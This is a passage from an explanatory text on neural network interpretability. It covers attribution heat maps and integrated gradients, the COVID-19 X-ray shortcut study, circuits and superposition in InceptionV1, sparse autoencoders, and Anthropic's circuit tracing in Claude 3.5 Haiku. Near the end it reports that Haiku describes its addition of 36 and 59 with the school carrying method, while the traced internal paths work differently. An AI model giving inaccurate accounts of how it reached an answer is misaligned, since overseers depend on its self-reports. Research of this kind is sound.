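Input attribution, unlike feature visualization, starts from one particular output. One example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and made heat maps of their predictions. Many of the highlighted pixels lay outside the lungs, so the researchers edited X-rays to test whether those pixels affected the output.

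### Training on images from separate sources

DeGrave and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that earlier COVID-19 studies had used. They started with a copy trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with 15 output units (one for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings), and trained the whole network on X-rays. The positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients and came from a public repository of images gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at a single American hospital.

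Because all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another, any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicted the label. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that this lets a system "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology."

The network did well on new X-rays from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. That collection had 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on Spanish images and poorly on the original collection. This surprised the researchers, who had expected images from one region to contain fewer shortcuts, but the Spanish positives and negatives still came from different sets of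 hospitals and different years.

Poor results on new images can have other causes. An overly complex network might be more prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models showed the same drop. The published images might show clearer signs of disease than ordinary X-rays of patients with a positive laboratory test, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Shortcuts were therefore the best explanation, but these tests could not show which shortcuts the network used.

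### Gradient maps and class activation maps

The simplest heat map uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues treat the network as approximately linear near the image I₀:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S is the class score, and w has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. The value of the map at row i and column j is the largest of the pixel's three entries, ignoring signs:

M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

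The small network from the first section, whose output is y = 3·max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 2), has gradient (4, −2) at (2, 1), so the map would show 4 and 2. Without the signs, a viewer can't tell which input raises the output and which lowers it.

Simonyan and colleagues combined these maps with a colour-based method to find the outlines of objects. They had trained their network without any information about where the objects were, and their error in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The bright pixels evidently tend to lie on the object. But a network may also use the surroundings, so a map that covers the object neatly is not necessarily more faithful than one that doesn't.

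Class activation mapping produces a coarser map by multiplying each channel of the last convolutional layer by that channel's weight for the chosen class and adding the results at each position. Grad-CAM, a later version, gets the channel weights from gradients, so it works with more kinds of network. Both highlight regions rather than single pixels, because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

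The gradient also fails when the output has levelled off. Take the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output is 1 instead of 0 only because x increased.

### Integrated gradients

This example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the network might detect. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

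IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For f, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between input and baseline gives a credit of 1.

For the small network, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the points on the line are (2α, α):

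1. The sum inside h1 is 2α − α = α, so h1 is active all the way. Its outgoing weight is 3, so it contributes 3 to the gradient for x1 and −3 to the gradient for x2.
2. The sum inside h2 is 3α − 2, which is positive only when α exceeds 2/3. During that last third, h2 adds 1 to both gradients, or 1/3 on average.
3. The average gradient is therefore 10/3 for x1 and −8/3 for x2.
4. x1 has moved by 2 and x2 by 1, so x1 receives 20/3 and x2 receives −8/3.

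These credits sum to 4, the network's output. Gradient times input gave 8 and −2, which sum to 6 instead of 4 because the method treats h2 as active from the start.

The credits always sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the average with 20 to 300 points along the line.

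Many other ways of dividing the output are also complete, including integrating gradients along any other path from the baseline to the input. The straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Shapley values, which average over several paths, also do this. The two methods can still disagree. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

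### How the baseline changes the credit

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of path. For the small network's input (2, 1), three baselines give very different credits:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 20/3 | −8/3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Even the sign of x2's credit depends on the baseline, as it does when we remove an input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, which would rule out (2, 2) but leave both (0, 0) and (1, 1) as options.

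For images, they suggest a black baseline. A black pixel in the actual image always gets zero credit because its value is the same in the baseline. This is awkward for X-rays, where the air-filled lungs appear dark. DeGrave and colleagues instead used Expected Gradients, which averages the credits over many baselines. In the small network, averaging equally over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) would give x1 a credit of 16/3 and x2 a credit of −4/3.

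The baselines were the COVID-negative training images, so each map explained how the output for one X-ray differed from the average output for those images. For several X-rays, baselines from the other collection gave similar maps, which makes it less likely that the highlighted regions were due to the choice of baseline.

### What the X-ray maps highlighted

Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the positive and negative images. Other bright areas included arrows from the published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. In the map for one positive X-ray, only the diaphragm stood out.

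A heat map shows which pixels influenced the classifier's output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If the map highlights the edge of an X-ray, the cause could be the patient's position, the direction of the X-rays or the image processing. To get more specific clues, the researchers trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The lungs looked denser in images converted to positive and clearer in those converted to negative, but the networks often also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

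The classifiers reliably gave converted images the new label, but each conversion changed several things at once, so this doesn't show which change was responsible. The converting networks also learned from the X-rays rather than from the classifiers, so their changes show differences a classifier could use to separate the two groups, without showing which ones it used.

### Editing the X-rays

The researchers therefore changed one thing at a time. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, measured the effect on each output, and compared it with the effects of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size. In a separate test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, and compared the effect with that of placing 1,000 random patches in the same corners.

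| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the marker from the negative one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray receives the marker from the positive one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray move to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the published p-values. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so with natural logarithms an increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. If the network had given the negative X-ray a 0.1% chance of COVID-19, the new marker would have raised it to 99.9%, even though the patient's lungs had not changed.

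These edits established that the markers and the position of the shoulders affected the output, which the heat maps alone had not done. The maps were still useful for choosing what to edit. In the shoulder test, the map highlighted the shoulders only after the researchers had moved them, so a map of the original negative image would not have revealed the problem.

The random patches matter because, as Sundararajan and colleagues had warned, an edit may change a network's score simply because the network has never seen such an odd image. The random patches made odd images too, but hardly any had as much effect. Oddness also wouldn't explain why the same exchange lowered the output for one X-ray and raised it for the other. Exchanging markers between two negative X-rays would have helped to separate the effect of the marker's style from the effect of simply having a new marker.

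The figures in the table come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how much of the network's overall performance depended on markers. DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only a minority of that performance reflected real signs of disease. They reason that half of it was lost on new images and that some of the rest may come from shortcuts present in both collections, such as the patient's position. They didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts, so their conclusion is plausible but not established. Their warning that testing a network at another hospital can miss any shortcut that also works there is better supported.

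### Maps that survive random weights

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test the methods that produce heat maps. They randomized networks one layer after another, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. The networks included a later Inception classifier trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

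Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each max function, produced almost the same map however many layers were random, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines the shapes in an image. Judging maps by eye is risky because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

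With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomized several groups of layers, and the pixels ranked by size of credit stayed in a similar order. But when the credits' signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the image's pattern appears in the map. A black pixel behind a handwritten digit gets zero credit whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out even in a random network's map.

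Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. Gradient maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label.

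*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes this kind of test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Their maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. When a picture has a single prominent object, the maps of trained and random networks may both outline it, so their similarity doesn't prove that the method is useless.

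*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported more favourable results for integrated gradients. The method's correlation fell close to zero after the first randomization, and every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified on the backward pass was sensitive to the weights. The paper also reported that results depend on how one randomizes the weights.

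If a method's maps don't change with the network's weights, it fails the original test, and that is still a good reason not to use it to find errors in the network. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a map can change completely with the weights and still attribute the output to the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of vision transformer and takes the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees," but the test doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

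### What completeness cannot guarantee

Completeness limits what we can learn from the credits, even though it seems a desirable property. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this limit for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a network's output is a sum of separate functions of each input, the credit for an input depends only on its own function. The theorem covers SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients, including versions that average over baselines as the X-ray study did. It does not cover the plain gradient.

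An input's credit can be correct as a total without showing whether raising that input would raise or lower the output. For example, let f(x) = x/2, and let g rise from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then fall to 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives x a credit of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 2 increases f and, if g keeps falling, decreases g.

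In general, suppose a person wants to know which of two behaviours a network shows when one input changes within some range. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks with the first behaviour, that the person's rule correctly identifies it. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. If the rule uses only the credits, then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which achieves ½ + ½ = 1. In the proof, the baseline lies far from the actual input, so changing the network's behaviour there can give the credit any desired value without affecting behaviour near the input. This requires only that the network could be any of a fairly wide range of piecewise linear functions, which ordinary networks can compute. Like the previous section's theorem about a unit's extremes, the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show that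 the method usually fails.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. One is recourse, such as working out whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure to get approval. The other is detecting spurious features, such as checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted diagnosis. In the second task, a feature with zero credit can still affect the output. In the table of baselines above, x2 gets zero credit from the baseline (1, 1), even though raising it lowers the output at a rate of 2. From the baseline (2, 2), it gets positive credit, which wrongly suggests that raising it would increase the output.

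DeGrave and colleagues justified their choice of method by writing that it provably gives credit to important pixels. The proof applies when an image differs from the baseline in just one input and the output also differs. It doesn't cover an ordinary X-ray, which is another reason their edits were necessary.

The plain gradient does better when the question is about a sufficiently small change, because that is exactly what it measures. In experiments on five tables of data and three image collections, with ten trained networks for each, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient and two other methods that look only near the actual input were sometimes much better on the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image tests asked about single pixels, whereas a person reading a heat map usually looks at whole regions such as a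 marker, so these results say little about that use. (The theorem itself does extend to groups of inputs.)

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the network on many altered inputs. This can take a lot of computation. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The marker exchange uses the same approach but takes less computation, because the researchers already had a particular feature in mind.

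Another proposal is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. For example, at (1, 1), the function min(x1, x2) drops by 1 whether one input or both are set to zero. If each input has a score of 1, the scores wrongly predict a drop of 2 when both are removed. A single score of 1 for the pair correctly describes their joint effect, but someone still has to decide which inputs belong together.

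### Recommendations since 2025

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 advice to first specify what an attribution should measure also applies to the X-ray classifier. The question of which pixels explain a diagnosis is too vague to have one answer, but an edited image can show whether the diagnosis would change if the marker came from another hospital.

Work on medical images puts more emphasis on preventing the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) recommends examining the images before training a network, so that developers can correct for differences such as patient position and text annotations. It warns that adding data does not necessarily help. If the new positives and negatives still come from separate hospitals, a larger collection contains more examples of the same shortcut.

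Researchers can also search a collection for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to separate positive from negative X-rays by a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network does better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. Both properties predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That result rules out only the shortcuts the researchers looked for, so a network trained on one of those three collections could still have learned to use the markers.

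## A car detector traced through the units of an image classifier

The X-ray heat maps highlighted the laterality markers but did not show how the network turned a marker into a diagnosis. Showing that requires following the connections between units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for parts of InceptionV1, the network used in DeepDream. It traces circuits, which are sets of connected units and the weights between them. One of these circuits leads to a unit that detects cars.

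### Reading the car unit's weights

The car unit is a channel in a layer called mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network. Its inputs include units in the previous layer that respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. Because the layer applies a filter, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, for instance 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the earlier unit raises the car unit's activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues found that the car unit responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and to wheels at the bottom.

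A simplified version with only two positions and invented weights shows what such a pattern does:

| Earlier unit | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

Suppose each earlier unit has an activation of 1 wherever its part appears, and the car unit adds a constant of −3. An upright car, with its body in both positions, gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 3. The same car upside down gives −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −3, which the max function turns into zero. A bicycle, with wheels at the bottom and no windows or body, gives 2 − 3 = −1, which also becomes zero. A list of the parts alone would not show that the unit detects their arrangement.

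This reading depends on knowing what the earlier units detect. Olah writes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons." Positive weights along the bottom of a grid are hard to interpret until we know that the earlier unit responds to wheels. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares the weights to the code of a program and feature visualizations to its variable names. A visualization can be misleading, as the altered feather unit showed. Checking that the wheel unit detects wheels requires examining its inputs, then their inputs, and if necessary continuing back to the pixels.

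The published grids are also approximate. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a smaller intermediate set of units, and Olah and colleagues multiply the weights on either side to get a single grid, ignoring the max function in between. If the weight into an intermediate unit is 2 and the weight out of it is 3, the grid shows 6, but the real effect is zero whenever other inputs keep the intermediate sum well below zero.

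Some circuits extend over more layers. In one that spans four, separate units respond to dog heads facing left and right, with negative weights between the two sides. Later units combine the two sides and respond to a head facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because a unit that ignored the positions of the eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They report no such edit for the car unit, so they base their account on the weights and on what the unit's inputs appear to detect. Members of the same group tested a simpler family of units much more thoroughly.

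### Testing the curve detectors

Ten units in mixed3b, an earlier layer, respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week to understand these units but spent months on them (*Curve Detectors*, 2020).

In one test, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the units. His categories were curves at the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, curves at a clearly different orientation, and unrelated images. The photographs with the highest activations were reliably curves. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from images where he had seen no curve.

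How much this matters depends on how the images are counted. The researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the unit's average, so ten images with an activation of 100 count as much as 1,000 with an activation of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. As evidence, they visualized which units in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and these pictures often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But some of those earlier units are curve detectors themselves, so their pictures would tend to show curves anyway.

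Drawn curves gave the researchers more control. Some raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles had less effect than smooth arcs. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. When the researchers rotated photographs, one unit's activation fell as its neighbour's rose.

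The weights fit this behaviour. Each curve unit has positive weights from smaller curve detectors of similar orientation in the previous layer, and these weights lie along the curve. Detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions. The pattern of weights rotates with the curve from one unit to the next.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then gave this account its hardest test by rebuilding the circuit, which has roughly 50,000 weights. Olah set the replacement's weights by hand, using only the principles the group had worked out. The handmade units approximated the originals' activations on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well than the originals. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, inserting the handmade units into the network "(mostly)" recovered its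 original performance.

This is much stronger evidence than a feature visualization, because a wrong account of the circuit would be unlikely to produce a working copy, and the comparison covers weak activations as well as the strongest. But "mostly" is vague, and the differences between the copy and the original may involve the many small weights whose role the researchers say they don't understand. The curve units were also easier to explain, because one design, rotated, accounts for all ten. A car unit doesn't belong to a family of rotated copies, so its wiring needs a separate explanation.

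Finding the relevant part of a network is easier to automate than explaining how that part works. Andrade (2025) pruned an image network to isolate a separate circuit for each category. The circuits had an average sparsity of 45.3% and, when used in place of the full network, kept 90.9% of its accuracy. Each category therefore depends on only part of the network, but that part is still about half of it, far too much for a person to read weight by weight.

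### Cars stored in dog units

The car circuit becomes harder to follow in the next layer. Olah and colleagues were surprised that the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of creating another unit just for cars there. Other units also mix unrelated things, such as the one mentioned earlier whose pictures showed both cats and cars.

Such units make weights hard to interpret. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairings, and nobody can tell from that weight which pairings matter.

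Olah and colleagues explain the mixing as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The network had already detected cars in a dedicated unit, so they infer that the mixing was not simply a failure to detect cars and dogs separately. Sharing units leaves more of them free for other features and does little harm if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

Two units, u1 and u2, are enough to store three features. Suppose a dog with pointed ears sets u1 to 1, a dog with floppy ears sets u2 to 1, and a car adds 1 to both. The next layer can recover the features with these sums:

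pointed ears = max(0, u1 − u2)

floppy ears = max(0, u2 − u1)

car = max(0, u1 + u2 − 1)

| Picture | u1, u2 | Pointed ears | Floppy ears | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with pointed ears | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with floppy ears | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog with pointed ears | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows are correct, although neither unit has a single meaning. The last two contain errors. Two dogs together are indistinguishable from a car, and the last picture gets a car score of 2 instead of 1.

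Such errors become less common as the features become rarer. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, the activations (1, 1) mean a car 99 times out of 100. If each appears in half of all pictures, they mean a car only half the time. In his talk, Olah describes small networks, trained on artificial features, that fit this pattern. When the features are common, such a network stores only as many as it has dimensions. As they become rarer, it stores more, up to five in two dimensions.

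Each feature in the example is a direction in the space of activations, such as (1, 1) for the car. A layer with n units has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, and features stored along these interfere only slightly. A large layer can therefore store many more features than it has units. The evidence that real networks do this is less direct than the evidence for small networks, because nobody has a list of the features a real network should contain.

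### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier try to recover such directions from the activations alone. An autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which cannot be negative. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the f values, to minimize

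(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

with every direction scaled to length 1. The second term is a penalty that favours explanations with few active features, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the autoencoder in the example has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could describe the activations (1, 1) as two dogs with f values of 1 each, a total of 2, or as one car with an f value of 1.41. The penalty favours the car, but it also distorts the result slightly by shrinking the f values. With λ at 0.2, the best value for the car is 1.31 instead of 1.41.

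In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders of this kind on five early layers, the last of which, mixed3b, contains the curve units. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as there were activations to approximate. Most positions in a photograph produce weak activations, so she sampled positions with strong ones more often. During training, each autoencoder processed five billion sets of activations.

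Some of the resulting features were clearer than any single unit. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorize contributed to features for brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast and fine stripes. Another, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. The autoencoder for mixed3b also found curve features at orientations that none of the ten curve units covers. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, helped fill them.

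Gorton calls her work a very early report and offers these cases as examples, without measuring how typical they are. The five layers also come before the one in which cars and dogs share units, so her results don't show whether an autoencoder would separate the two.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

One of Gorton's results shows a difficulty with treating the features as the network's basic variables. A double curve unit separated mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves, and a third that was still a double curve. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single curve features rose.

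This supports her suspicion, and two separate curves are easier to describe. But the classifier was the same, and only the penalty, which the researcher chooses, had changed. To establish that the network treats the two curves separately, one would have to change them one at a time and show that later layers respond differently to each change.

The number of features allowed also matters. In the example with cars and dogs, an autoencoder limited to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces every row of the table exactly but describes each car as two dogs. With three directions, it can represent the car separately. With a fourth, along (2, 1), it could describe a car with a pointed-eared dog by a single f value of 2.24, instead of separate car and dog values totalling 2.41. If the pair is common enough, the penalty therefore favours a combined feature, even though the example was built from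 only three features. All these autoencoders can approximate the activations well, so a small error does not prove that an autoencoder's features are the ones the network uses.

An autoencoder trained on one layer also doesn't show how its features arise from those of earlier layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, address this with a method first used on language models. They studied two vision transformers from CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. Each layer of a transformer contains a block that processes every position separately. A cross-layer transcoder approximates the block's output as a sum of contributions from sparse features in the same layer and all earlier ones:

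output of layer 3 ≈ part from layer 1 + part from layer 2 + part from layer 3

Averaged over layers, the transcoders accounted for 85% to 95% of the variation in the blocks' outputs, depending on the transformer, the images and how the researchers enforced sparsity. The middle layers were the hardest to approximate. When transcoders replaced the blocks, the classifier kept its accuracy in some settings, mainly when the researchers replaced blocks only in later layers or only at the one position that collects information about the whole image. Errors in one replaced layer affect the input to the next, so they can build up.

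For that position, the credit was spread over many earlier layers, but for ordinary image patches, each layer mostly accounted for its own output. The researchers tested the scores by removing layers from the final sum. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers recovered the original accuracy, and removing just the highest-scoring one reduced it substantially.

These interventions are good evidence about which layers matter to the result, but weaker evidence about the individual features. A transcoder trained with a different number of features could produce much the same layer scores from a different set of them, just as two of the autoencoders above reproduce the activations (1, 1) equally well, one with a car and the other with two dogs.

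## A language model's answer traced through its internal features

Cross-layer transcoders, which Chatzoudis and colleagues applied to CLIP, come from research by the AI company Anthropic on its own language models. In March 2025, the company published two companion papers that use them to trace single answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

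Their introductory example is the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data. The output is "Austin" either way, so Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model for a step that represents Texas, which is named in neither the prompt nor the answer.

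### From a prompt to the next word

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. "Austin" comes from a single run, so any step involving Texas must happen between the layers, without written reasoning.

The model keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, and two kinds of layers add to these vectors. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. The attention pattern, which the model computes for each text, sets how much each position receives from each earlier one. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using units much like those in the small network. The model computes the next token's scores from the vector at the last position, here "is", so information about Dallas has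 to reach that position.

### A substitute model built from features

Single units are often hard to interpret because of superposition, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the units of the MLP layers with sparse features. They labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

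The substitute is far from exact. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer research model. When the researchers ran the smaller model with features in place of its MLP layers, its most likely next token matched the original's half the time. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

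The researchers correct the substitute separately for each prompt they study. If an MLP layer's real output at some position is 5 and the features supply 4, an "error node" adds the missing 1. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then produces exactly the same scores as the original.

This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. On another prompt, the layer's real output might be 9 while the features supply 6. Adding the old correction of 1 would give only 7, so each prompt needs its own correction.

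### The attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues then calculate how the features affect one another on this prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. An edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the value

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, from a capital feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1, and from an error node that contributes −1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives effects of 6 and 4, so the total input, including the error node, is 9.

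This is gradient times input again. Unlike in the small network, the effects add up to a feature's total input before its threshold is applied, because the transcoder's features replace the max functions and the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the effects, rescales those entering each node so that they sum to 1, and puts the resulting shares into a matrix A. The influence of every node on every other is

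B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A contains the direct effects, A² the effects along paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose the score for "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from Texas, 0.3 from "capital" and 0.1 directly from Dallas, while Texas gets 0.8 from Dallas and 0.2 from an error node. The influence of Dallas on the score is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and that of the error node is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

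The program keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so a person groups features with related meanings, such as several that respond to Texas, and draws a simplified diagram of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

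### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", directly and through a group of "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin, which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

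Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it with interventions on the original model. They inhibited each group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, a stronger change than removing the features. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

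The researchers then replaced the intermediate step. They found a group of California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with other places. Some that were not US states needed stronger activation, which suggests that their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

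The procedure holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the answer as the most important evidence. The swap is persuasive by this standard because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce "Sacramento" when only the state features change. However, the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the Texas features and how much through the memorized link.

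### Adding 36 and 59

The second example compares the method traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with the model's own description of it. The model correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked to explain briefly how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The attribution graph instead contains one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that deals only with the last digits. In the first, features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

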